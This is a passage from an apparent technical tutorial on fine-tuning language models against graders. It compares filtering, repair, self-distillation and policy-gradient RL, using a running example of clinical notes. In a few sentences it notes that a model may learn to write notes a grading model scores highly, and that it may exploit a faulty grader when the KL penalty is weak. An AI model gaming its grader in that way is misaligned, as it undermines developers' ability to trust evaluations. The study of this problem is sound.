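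In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained models to analyse weather data, using questions with answers that a program could check. They kept at most two attempts per question, chosen from those that earned full marks and used the required tool, and preferred attempts with fewer errors in running code, fewer steps and fewer tokens. They compared filtering alone, RL alone, and filtering followed by RL. All three improved on the base models. RL alone worked best for a model with 4 billion parameters, and filtering followed by RL worked best for one with 27 billion. They trained each configuration once, so this difference may be due to chance, but the larger model's result is a reason to consider filtering first even when planning to use RL.

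Filtering can also make a model's answers less varied. The formula for $q$ preserves the relative frequencies of two answers that the grader accepts equally often, but many graders accept unusual good answers less often than familiar ones. Suppose that 10% of the good notes have an unusual layout, and that on each reading the grader passes 90% of the familiar notes but only 60% of the unusual ones. Each round multiplies the ratio of unusual to familiar notes by two-thirds. After five rounds, unusual notes make up 1.4% of the good notes, even though the grader never preferred a bad note to a good one.

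A rule that prefers short answers has a similar effect on long ones, and so does chance when the training set for a round is small. Developers can limit the loss by stopping after one or two rounds or by sampling more widely. They should also measure how often a large batch of attempts contains a good answer, because single-attempt accuracy can keep rising while that figure falls.

### Repairing failed attempts

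Filtering throws away most of what a weak model writes, including notes with only one mistake. *Repair* tries to fix these notes instead. The model writes a draft, the grader or a person explains what is wrong with it, and the model, or another one, revises it in response. The grader scores the revision, and the cycle repeats until the note passes or the developer gives up. The developer then trains the model to produce the accepted revision from the original prompt, without the draft or the criticism.

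In the running example, 5% of drafts pass. If each round of revision repairs 40% of the remaining failures, the share of transcripts with an accepted note after three rounds is

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.6^3 \approx 0.79.$$

This takes an average of 2.9 drafts and revisions per transcript, or 3.6 per accepted note, compared with 20 for filtering. The model would need about 31 attempts per transcript to find an accepted note for as many transcripts by sampling alone.

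The 40% figure is an assumption, and it probably wouldn't hold for three rounds, because the easiest failures are repaired first. If half the failures have a 70% chance of repair in each round and the other half have a 10% chance, the first round still repairs 40%, but after three rounds only 64% of the transcripts have an accepted note. Repair therefore introduces its own bias towards mistakes that are easy to fix.

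Repair has the greatest advantage over filtering on tasks with many requirements, because it keeps the parts of a draft that are already right. Suppose a note must satisfy 20 independent requirements, and a draft meets each with a probability of 80%. Only 1.2% of drafts meet all 20, so filtering needs about 87 attempts per accepted note. But a typical draft fails only four requirements. If a revision fixes each failure with a probability of 80% and breaks nothing else, 44% of notes pass after one revision and 85% after two.

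The distribution of repaired answers depends on everyone involved in making them. Write $F(c \mid x, y_0)$ for the probability of criticism $c$ of the draft $y_0$, and $R(y \mid x, y_0, c)$ for the probability of the revision. After one round, the accepted revisions follow

$$q(y \mid x) \propto a(x, y) \sum_{y_0,\, c} \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\, F(c \mid x, y_0)\, R(y \mid x, y_0, c).$$

Repairing attempts can add answers to the training set that the base model would almost never write, which is impossible with filtering alone. But when a stronger model writes the revisions, the procedure is partly distillation and has the same drawbacks.

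A student model can also learn to invent facts when a person writes the criticism. If a clinician points out an allergy that appears only in the patient's file, the grader will rightly pass the revised note, but the student then trains on that note without seeing the file. The developer should either put the file in the prompt or limit the criticism to mistakes the student could have avoided with the information it had.

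### Human feedback on summaries

Early work on repair used criticism written by people. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) first tested whether models could follow such criticism. They gave GPT-3 models of different sizes a sentence containing up to 10 offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific ones. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the expected sentence exactly.

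| Model | Correct revisions, original model | Correct revisions, instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-3 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| 175 billion parameters | 38.5% | 35.8% |

A find-and-replace program would do this perfectly, so even the best result is poor. The models are also old, and today's small models may follow corrections far better than a 2020 model of the same size. The test is still worth copying before letting a model revise its own notes. A developer can give the model 100 failed notes with clear criticism and count how many revisions pass.

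Scheurer and colleagues then turned to summaries of Reddit posts, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. For each of 5,000 training posts, an annotator compared two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens. The instruction-trained version of the largest GPT-3 produced five revisions of the criticised summary. The researchers asked the same model whether each revision was an improvement, using five differently worded questions, and kept the revision with the highest average probability of "yes". They then fine-tuned the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

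The annotators also wrote ideal summaries of the same posts, which let Scheurer and colleagues compare repair with good demonstrations. People preferred these ideal summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time. Even so, fine-tuning on the repaired summaries worked as well as or better than fine-tuning on the ideal ones at every training set size tested. Scheurer and colleagues got their best results by also training a reward model on the comparisons and using it to choose the best of 64 summaries from the fine-tuned model. People preferred the chosen summaries to the human-written ones 50.8% of the time, effectively a tie.

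The criticism may not account for all of this success, for two reasons. The revisions came from an instruction-trained model and the student was not one, so the student may have gained from imitating a better summariser. And if the repaired summaries were longer than the human-written ones, people may have preferred them partly for their length. The model's choice of revision beat a randomly chosen one 56% of the time, but the longest revision won 65% of the time.

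### Repaired clinical notes

A language model can also write the criticism, so no person has to read each draft. Baseten, a company that sells AI infrastructure, calls its version *iterative SFT*. Its researchers tested it on dental and emergency-department notes, using graders they had developed with experts over several weeks. They trained Qwen3-32B on notes written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, either first drafts or versions Gemini had revised until they passed. Notes typically needed one or two rounds of revision.

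With 25,000 training examples, the model trained on Gemini's first drafts scored 52% to 56% of the available marks on the two tasks, while the model trained on repaired notes scored 66% to 78%. To improve the score by 25%, the researchers needed six to seven times as many first drafts as repaired notes. They acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison of cost, because repair requires many extra calls to Gemini.

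The result fits the earlier account of imitation, in which better demonstrations raise the level at which SFT stalls. Every repaired note in the training set had full marks from the grader, but the student still lost between 22% and 34% of the marks on new notes. It may have been unable to reproduce what Gemini did, or it may have made mistakes partway through a note.

This is a vendor's report on its own method, and Gemini wrote, revised and graded the training notes. Gemini also scored the students' notes, so some of the gain could come from learning to write notes that Gemini scores highly. Blind scoring by clinicians would show whether it did. The comparison also doesn't show how much the revisions contributed. A third model, trained only on the first drafts that passed, would have shown how much of the improvement came from discarding bad notes.

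Baseten argues for repair over filtering because it expects filtering to become exponentially more expensive as tasks get harder. The number of attempts per accepted answer is one divided by the pass rate, so it grows exponentially only if the pass rate shrinks exponentially. That can happen as the number of independent requirements increases, as in the example with 20 of them, and long clinical notes have many.

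Baseten also argues that a model learns more from a repaired answer than from a score. A score is one number, while a repaired note of 1,000 tokens gives the model 1,000 predictions to correct. But many of those corrections may concern harmless wording, which can far outweigh dangerous errors in the loss. A model that trains on Gemini's revisions also has to learn Gemini's style. Baseten suggests having the student, or a closely related model, write the revisions instead, so that they stay closer to what the student would write anyway, but this works only if the student can follow criticism.

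### Repaired images that made a model worse

Repaired answers that pass the grader don't always make good training data. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Qwen-Image, which generates pictures from written prompts. When they asked for a photo of two sinks, for example, it drew one. A second model that reads images and text pointed out the mistake, and a third rewrote the prompt to describe two sinks side by side. Qwen-Image then drew a new picture from the longer prompt. If the new picture satisfied the original prompt, the researchers paired it with that prompt as a demonstration.

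Fine-tuning on these pictures quickly made the model worse. The table shows the share of 750 checks, such as the number of objects or their colour, that the model passed on 100 test prompts. The last column shows results for an alternative, *self-distillation*, which uses the same kind of feedback but doesn't copy the repaired picture.

| Training updates | SFT on repaired pictures | Self-distillation |
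|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.67% | 80.53% |
| 30 | 78.00% | 80.13% |
| 50 | 72.53% | 82.53% |

After 50 SFT updates, the share of pictures that passed every check had fallen from 28% to 11%, and an automated rating of visual quality from 6.64 to 4.74 out of 10. Each training picture had passed a check against the original prompt, and Qwen-Image had generated them all itself, so another model's style can't explain the decline.

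SFT and self-distillation used different learning rates and collections of feedback. The learning rate probably doesn't explain SFT's decline, because another SFT run at the higher rate used for self-distillation declined even faster, to 66.40% after only 20 updates. Wu and colleagues suspect that SFT needs a more careful choice of prompts and extra measures to keep the model from changing too much.

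Another possible explanation is the mismatch described earlier for programs that imitate expert drivers. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. SFT trained the model on finished pictures with noise added, while self-distillation trained it on the half-finished pictures that the model itself produced. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It does show that a developer should test the model early in training, even if every demonstration has passed the grader. It doesn't show that SFT on accepted answers usually fails, since the models that Lee and Liang trained improved over thousands of updates.

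### Learning from feedback without copying the repaired answer

A model predicts better when it can see feedback, and self-distillation trains it to make those better predictions without the feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues applied this to language models in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), training a model towards the next-token predictions it makes when it can see feedback.

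For clinical notes, the model would write a note $y$ from the transcript $x$ and receive feedback $c$. A copy of the model would then read the transcript, the feedback and the note, and give its own probabilities for the next token at every position. One suitable loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big),$$

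where $\bar\theta$ stands for the copy's parameters, which this training step leaves alone. It has the same form as on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the same model with more information.

Feedback can therefore concentrate training on serious errors, as a better-informed teacher did in the earlier allergy example. If the feedback includes the fact that the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy, the copy assigns a higher probability to "allergic". Its probabilities for "reports" and "describes" a headache stay the same, so that word choice adds nothing to the loss.

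In the image version, the copy receives the rewritten prompt and the student receives the original one. At each of the six noisiest steps out of 20, training moves the student's prediction towards the copy's. The copy's parameters slowly follow the student's, so the copy improves during training. Wu and colleagues also tested a newer generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, on GenEval2, a benchmark whose prompts each contain several requirements. Its score rose from 13.3 to 40.4 out of 100 after 150 updates, averaged over three runs.

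Much of that gain didn't depend on criticism. In a control run, the copy saw a prompt that another model had expanded without looking at any picture. The score rose by 19 points, compared with 26 in a matching run with criticism. So roughly three-quarters of the improvement could have come from learning to draw as if the prompt had been more detailed. A similar control would help developers tell whether a language model writes better notes only because the feedback repeats the instructions.

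The quality of the criticism mattered on some tests. With the older generator and criticism from a small open model, the GenEval2 score barely changed, from 32.9 to 32.4. With criticism from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, it rose from 33.0 to 35.5. Skipping the check that the rewritten prompt leads to an acceptable picture lowered the final score by only 1.4 points in a matched comparison on Qwen-Image-2.1, though Wu and colleagues ran that comparison just once.

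That check makes the data slow to collect. Depending on the benchmark and the stage of training, between 20% and 34% of attempts produced a usable correction. The rest may include first drafts that needed no repair, so these percentages aren't exact success rates for repair. In one run of 150 updates, the model needed 4,188 attempts to produce 1,202 usable corrections, and collecting them took 95% of the computing time.

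Training only on failures also reverses the bias of filtering. This experiment left out pictures that passed at first, so training concentrated on prompts the model found difficult. Scores rose most on prompts where the original model had done badly, and fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on the rest. Some of this would probably happen without training, because a picture that scores badly by chance tends to be followed by a better one. But a developer who trains only on repaired notes may want to add some that passed at the first attempt, so that the model doesn't get worse at routine consultations.

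Self-distillation doesn't require a stronger teacher, but the model must be able to use feedback. If it makes the same predictions with and without the feedback, the loss is zero and it learns nothing. The smallest GPT-3 followed simple corrections about 1% of the time, so it would have been a very poor teacher for itself.

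## Training directly on the grader's scores

Filtering and repair use the grader to choose answers for the model to imitate, but reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need any. The model writes several answers, the grader scores them, and each score determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely, and by how much.

### The policy gradient

The quantity to raise is still the mean score $J$. For a single prompt, its slope is

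$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

Researchers call this the *policy gradient*. Summing over every possible note is infeasible, but a developer can estimate the average from a few samples. The method uses only the grader's numerical score, so any of the graders described earlier will work.

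Developers usually subtract a *baseline* from the score and call the difference the *advantage*. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own answers, as in the calculation for unfiltered self-training. But it makes the gradient estimate less noisy and gives answers that score below the baseline a negative advantage. In each training step, the developer samples answers, multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its advantage, adds up the results and updates the model, then samples the next answers from the updated model.

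An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. As Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, the advantage of answer $i$ is its score $r_i$ minus the group's mean score $\bar{r}$, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the group's scores:

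$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

Suppose the model writes eight notes for one transcript, and they score 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.354. The table compares the resulting advantages with the weights the same notes would get under filtering.

| Notes | Score | Advantage | Weight when filtering at 0.5 | Weight when filtering at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
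| 5 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +2.12 | 1 | 1 |

Filtering discards the five failures, while the policy gradient makes them less probable. The policy gradient also weights each note by its advantage, so the best note counts three times as much as each mediocre one. The baseline rises as the model improves, so in a later group with a mean of 0.75, a note scoring 0.5 would have a negative advantage. A developer who filters has to raise the threshold by hand. If all eight notes had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

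Rare good answers still gain probability slowly. If each whole note has its own logit, as in the earlier calculation, the policy gradient from the base model changes the three logits in proportion to −0.12, +0.08 and +0.04. The mediocre note's logit at first rises twice as much as the best note's, because the model writes the mediocre note five times as often.

### What a failed answer teaches

From a failed answer, the model can learn what to avoid but not what to write instead. In the earlier example, the model gives "swelling" a probability of 0.5, "nausea" 0.3 and "pain" 0.2 after the words "Patient reports". If it writes "swelling" and the note fails, training lowers the logit of "swelling" in proportion to 0.5 and raises those of "nausea" and "pain" in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2, so "nausea" gains most even though "pain" is right. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness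 of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, point out that failures therefore shift probability towards alternatives that the model already rates as plausible.

The policy gradient also gives every token in a note the same advantage. If a note fails because of its diagnosis, training makes its correct allergy line less probable too. These errors tend to cancel over many notes, because training raises the probability of a phrase as much as it lowers it if the phrase appears equally often in notes of every quality. Harmless wording therefore adds noise but has no systematic effect. SFT, by contrast, makes every choice of wording in a demonstration more probable.

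Developers often save time by making several updates from one batch of answers, so the later updates use answers from a slightly outdated model. To correct for this, they multiply each token's term by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. PPO and GRPO also *clip* this ratio, which stops the batch from pushing a token's probability any further once it has changed by about 20%. Xiong and colleagues found that training worked worse with the ratio alone than with neither the ratio nor clipping.

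### Staying close to the base model

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before RL. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\, r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\, \|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a simple form:

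$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y')/\beta}.$$

This follows from substituting the formula into the objective, which then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy being trained, and it reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$.

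In the running example with $\beta = 0.25$, the three notes get factors of $e^0 = 1$, $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $e^4 \approx 54.6$. Multiplying the base probabilities by these and dividing by the total gives about 13%, 35% and 52%.

| $\beta$ | Notes scoring 0 | Notes scoring 0.5 | Notes scoring 1 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.175 |
| 1 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 0.27 |
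| 0.25 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 0.98 |

A note that the reference model never writes keeps a probability of zero at every value of $\beta$.

In principle, filtering and SFT can reach any distribution that RL with this penalty can. If the developer accepts every note that scores 1, 13.5% of those that score 0.5 and 1.8% of those that score 0, the accepted notes follow the 13/35/52 split, and SFT on enough of them would reproduce it. The developer has to generate about ten notes for each one accepted. In practice, the methods differ in how they use a limited number of samples.

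The penalty limits how far a model can exploit a faulty grader, but recent work often makes it very weak. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) sets the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001. If training reached the optimum, it would multiply the odds of one answer relative to another scoring 0.1 lower by $e^{100}$, so the length of training probably limits how much the model changes more than the penalty does.

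### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

SFT can itself be written as a policy gradient with an unusual reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Generalization of SFT* that, for a demonstration $y^*$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

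On the right, the model samples an answer and gets a reward only if the answer matches the demonstration word for word. The reward is one divided by the answer's probability, so it would be 20 for the best note in the running example and about 50 trillion for the 300-token note whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues blame this weighting for unstable training and poor generalisation. The enormous rewards exactly offset how rarely the model would produce the demonstration, so the gradient on a token's logit never exceeds 1 in size. But SFT still pushes hardest on the demonstration tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, and RL rarely samples those tokens.

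Their remedy, *dynamic fine-tuning*, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. The push on "pain", which has a probability of 0.2, falls from 0.8 to 0.16. For a token with a probability of 0.01, it falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with ordinary SFT and to 37.2% with dynamic fine-tuning. On the 2024 AIME competition, SFT lowered the model's score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 8.6%.

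The other four models also did better with dynamic fine-tuning than with SFT. The weighting suits a model that already gives good tokens a reasonable probability. If a demonstration contains a dose that the model gives a 1% probability, the method initially trains the model on that dose with a hundredth of the weight SFT would use. Dynamic fine-tuning also still needs demonstrations.

### Filtering compared with policy gradients

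The two methods can lead to the same result, so the practical question is which improves the model more with the same prompts, grader and number of samples. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles about sets of whole numbers, such as applying several filters to a range and counting what remains. A program could check every answer.

For filtering, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each training problem from the base model, then fine-tuned it on the correct ones. GRPO trained for 300 steps on answers sampled from the current model. Chaudhry tuned the learning rate and training length for filtering over 27 runs but used one published recipe for GRPO, so the tuning favoured filtering. Before this training, the base model solved 67.3% of 300 test problems. Each figure below is an average of three runs.

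| Training problems | Filtering | GRPO | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| The 73 mixed problems the base model solved sometimes but not always | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Chaudhry then repeated filtering for three rounds on the 73 problems, sampling each round from the latest model. This raised the score from 66.9% to 70.1%, recovering about 30% of the difference. Failures contributed at most the remaining 7.7 points here, because that remainder also reflects 300 rounds of fresh samples instead of three, a higher learning rate and more samples.

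Easy problems may also have made filtering less effective. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers. After GRPO training on this set, the model solved 58% of the hard test problems, compared with 29% for the base model. Filtering brought no improvement on them. Limiting the number of accepted answers per problem might have helped, as it did for Lee and Liang.

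Xiong and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of training on failures by generating new samples throughout training. They compared GRPO with a version of filtering that trained only on correct answers but used the same probability ratios and clipping. Both methods drew on about 860,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 56.3% with GRPO and 56.1% with filtering. A smaller LLaMA model rose from 13.1% to 28.4% with GRPO and 27.6% with filtering. Training without failures therefore kept about 99% of GRPO's gain in Qwen and 95% in LLaMA.

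Filtering also improved faster at first, but its answers quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it. A simple policy gradient that gave correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, with no group baseline, did worse than ignoring the wrong answers, reaching only 53.9% with Qwen and 24.2% with LLaMA. Most of GRPO's advantage over that method came from ignoring problems on which every attempt failed.

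Zhu and colleagues trained one model only on its correct answers and another only on its incorrect ones. They sampled eight answers from the current model for each of 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set.

| Training | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
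| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Leaving out failures reduced GRPO's 13.1-point gain on single attempts by 2.2 points, or 17%. On two smaller sets of competition problems, the model trained only on successes did about a point better than GRPO. Leaving out failures had a larger effect on variety, since the model trained only on successes left more problems unsolved after 256 attempts than GRPO did.

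Qwen3-4B was an exception. It can reason at length before answering, but the researchers trained it with that mode off. Training on successes alone did not improve it, while training on failures alone or with GRPO raised it to about 94% on MATH, roughly its score with the mode on. Rewarding successes may have reinforced the short style it already used, and penalising failures may have let it return to a better one.

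This suggests sampling from the latest model more often before training on failed answers. A developer who already filters can do this without building an RL system. Training on failures becomes more useful when filtering has made the answers too similar or has stopped improving the model.

### How much a score or a demonstration can teach

Baseten counts bits to argue that a model learns more from a repaired note than from a score. When a model learns from its own answer, only the score gives it new information about the task, because the model wrote the text itself. The running example has three possible scores, so each can carry at most $\log_2 3$, or 1.6 bits. Given how often the base model gets each score, the average is 1.1 bits. These figures don't depend on the length of the note.

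A demonstration's *surprise*, $-\log_2 \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, grows with its length. A 1,000-token note whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 152 bits. Baseten concludes that RL should need at least ten times as many calls to a grading model as training on repaired notes, though this is an expectation from the theory rather than a measurement.

But surprise doesn't measure quality, since a bad note can be just as surprising as a good one. In the earlier example, the 60 arbitrary choices of phrasing add 60 bits of surprise, while the allergy adds only 0.3.

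The argument also assumes that the demonstration is already close to ideal, as Baseten acknowledges. If a developer without gold-standard outputs has the model write the notes and a grader accepts one in 20, the accepted notes are 20 times as probable in the filtered set as under the model. This filtering adds $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, per accepted note, however long the note is. The rest of the note's surprise comes from the model's random choices. If the note is then repaired, any further information comes from the criticism and from whoever wrote the revision. Getting a large number of bits from a demonstration therefore depends on having a good writer, whichever training method the developer uses.

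A small amount of information can also improve accuracy substantially. During each of Chaudhry's GRPO runs, the verifier gave 19,200 pass-or-fail verdicts, which can carry at most 2.4 kilobytes. On the mixed problems, they raised accuracy by 11.5 points, while filtering gained 2.3 points with the same number of verdicts on the same problems. The base model could already solve 98% of a sample of test problems at least once in 64 attempts, so the verdicts only had to make it use that ability more reliably. A sentence stating an unfamiliar drug's dose would have taught the model that dose far more efficiently than verdicts could.

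A grader can provide more than one number. Separate pass/fail verdicts on 20 criteria carry up to 20 bits of information, but adding them into one score leaves at most 4.4 bits. This is a reason to keep the individual verdicts and written explanations, which self-distillation and repair can use.

### Generalisation to other tasks

A developer may also care how well a model does on tasks outside the training set. In 2025, Chu and colleagues compared SFT with RL and summarised the result in their title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. According to Wu, Zhou and colleagues, the comparison covered text and visual tasks, and also found that SFT was useful before RL because it stabilised the format of the answers.

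Later studies found similar differences with more closely matched data. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) examined abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for some observations. It compared models trained with RL to models trained with SFT on synthetic explanations for the same pool of tasks. RL did better on all 11 held-out tasks with Qwen3-4B, and on 9 of them with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The SFT models imitated fixed explanations, so weak explanations could account for part of the difference.

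Wang and colleagues used the same human-written answers for SFT, where models learned to imitate them, and for RL, where the reward was how closely the model's answer matched the human one in meaning. To compare meanings, another network converted each answer into a list of numbers. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow open-ended instructions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 21.0% of comparisons after SFT, 26.3% after RL and 30.7% after SFT followed by RL. Rewarding similarity to a reference answer can therefore teach a model more than training it to copy the answer, because the reward allows for different wording.

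*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) disputes the general rule and reports that SFT can generalise as well as RL given enough data from a suitable source. The two positions are compatible if RL's advantage comes largely from its data, which the model writes itself and keeps refreshing.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Fine-tuning can also damage skills that the training data don't cover. A model that learns to write better clinical notes may become worse at writing referral letters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, compared SFT and RL models that performed similarly on the new task, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks.

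SFT improved performance on the new task but weakened earlier skills, which RL left almost unchanged. The loss was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on other tasks. The same pattern appeared in a robot-control model.

Of the quantities the researchers tested, the KL divergence between the original and trained models' answers on the new task best predicted forgetting under both methods. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the models' weights or internal activations were much weaker predictors.

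The image experiment shows why correct demonstrations can still move a model too far. A network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Suppose that, for an even digit, the network answers "4" 30% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd digit the other 60%. Filtering out the wrong answers leaves 75% "4" and 25% "8". Demonstrations that are all "8" are just as correct, but a model trained on them would diverge from the original by 2.3 instead of 0.9. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with only correct answers, the filtered one is closest to the original by this measure. They also prove, for a simplified setting, that policy gradients converge to the closest correct policy available.

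This suggests the source of the answers matters more than the choice between SFT and RL. When the researchers used SFT with ideal labels they had worked out for the image task, the network forgot even less than with RL. In the science task, training only on correct answers sampled from the current model caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Adding incorrect answers to training on answers from another source didn't help.

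Other evidence complicates the KL explanation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its earlier skills than the SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. The two methods preserved skills about equally well while gains on the new task were small, and differed only after stronger training. The researchers suggest that SFT had reorganised more of the network's internals, which the divergence in its answers didn't reflect.

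How well the demonstrations match the model also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that after SFT on answers by Qwen3-32B, a Gemma model forgot much more widely than Qwen3-14B-Base. The Qwen model outperformed the RL models on a benchmark of science questions outside the training data. Part of the difference may be because the Gemma model had already received instruction training and the Qwen model had not.

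*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens in the demonstrations that contradict a confident prediction by the model. These tokens are common in SFT data and rare in answers the model writes itself. Leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested. But if a model is confident about the wrong dose, the correct dose in a demonstration is also one of these tokens, so a developer who leaves them all out may remove the most important corrections.

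SFT may also look worse than it has to because of how researchers tune it. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) points out that earlier studies often fixed the training recipe or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task alone. It cites work in which smaller learning rates did less damage to general skills while keeping comparable gains. As an example of the difficulty, the table shows Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on the TULU dataset.

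| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 25.0 | 20.0 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.4 | 48.9 | 57.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 44.0 | 41.6 | 44.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.7 | 65.2 | 62.8 |

Scores fell on three of the four benchmarks after SFT, but SFT used a learning rate ten times that of RL. Equal rates wouldn't make the comparison fair either, because the two methods have different objectives. Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings for both methods and still found a large difference, which suggests that tuning doesn't fully explain it. A developer who prefers SFT can try several learning rates, test each model on clinical notes and a few unrelated tasks, and choose the model that best balances the two.

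## When the base model almost never succeeds

Filtering and reinforcement learning (RL) can only use answers that the model itself generates. If a fraction $p$ of its answers to a prompt pass, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples passes is $1-(1-p)^k$. The table applies this formula to training with eight sampled answers per prompt.

| Pass rate | Groups of eight with no pass | Samples needed for a 95% chance of a pass |
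|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 59 |
| 1% | 92% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.92% | 29,956 |

If no sampled answer passes, filtering leaves no examples to train on, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail grader gets no training signal either. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a developer who samples eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts can expect only about eight prompts to have a passing answer, however accurate the grader is.

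### Vanishing gradients

Sampling more answers helps only to a limited extent, because the policy gradient shrinks with the pass rate $p$. Suppose each whole answer has its own logit, as in the earlier calculations, and only one answer passes. The policy gradient, averaged over the model's samples, raises that answer's logit in proportion to $p(1-p)$, while SFT on the same answer raises it in proportion to $1-p$. At a pass rate of 0.1%, these are about 0.001 and 0.999.

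Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the gradient of the mean score $J(x)$ on a prompt satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J(x) \rVert \le 6\,T\,\gamma\;\mathrm{SD}\big[r(x, y)\big]^{2/3}.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the raw token scores, and SD is the standard deviation of the scores of the model's answers to the prompt. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The mean score doesn't appear in the formula, so a model whose answers all score 0.5 is as stuck as one whose answers all score 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences between scores but can't help when all eight scores are equal.

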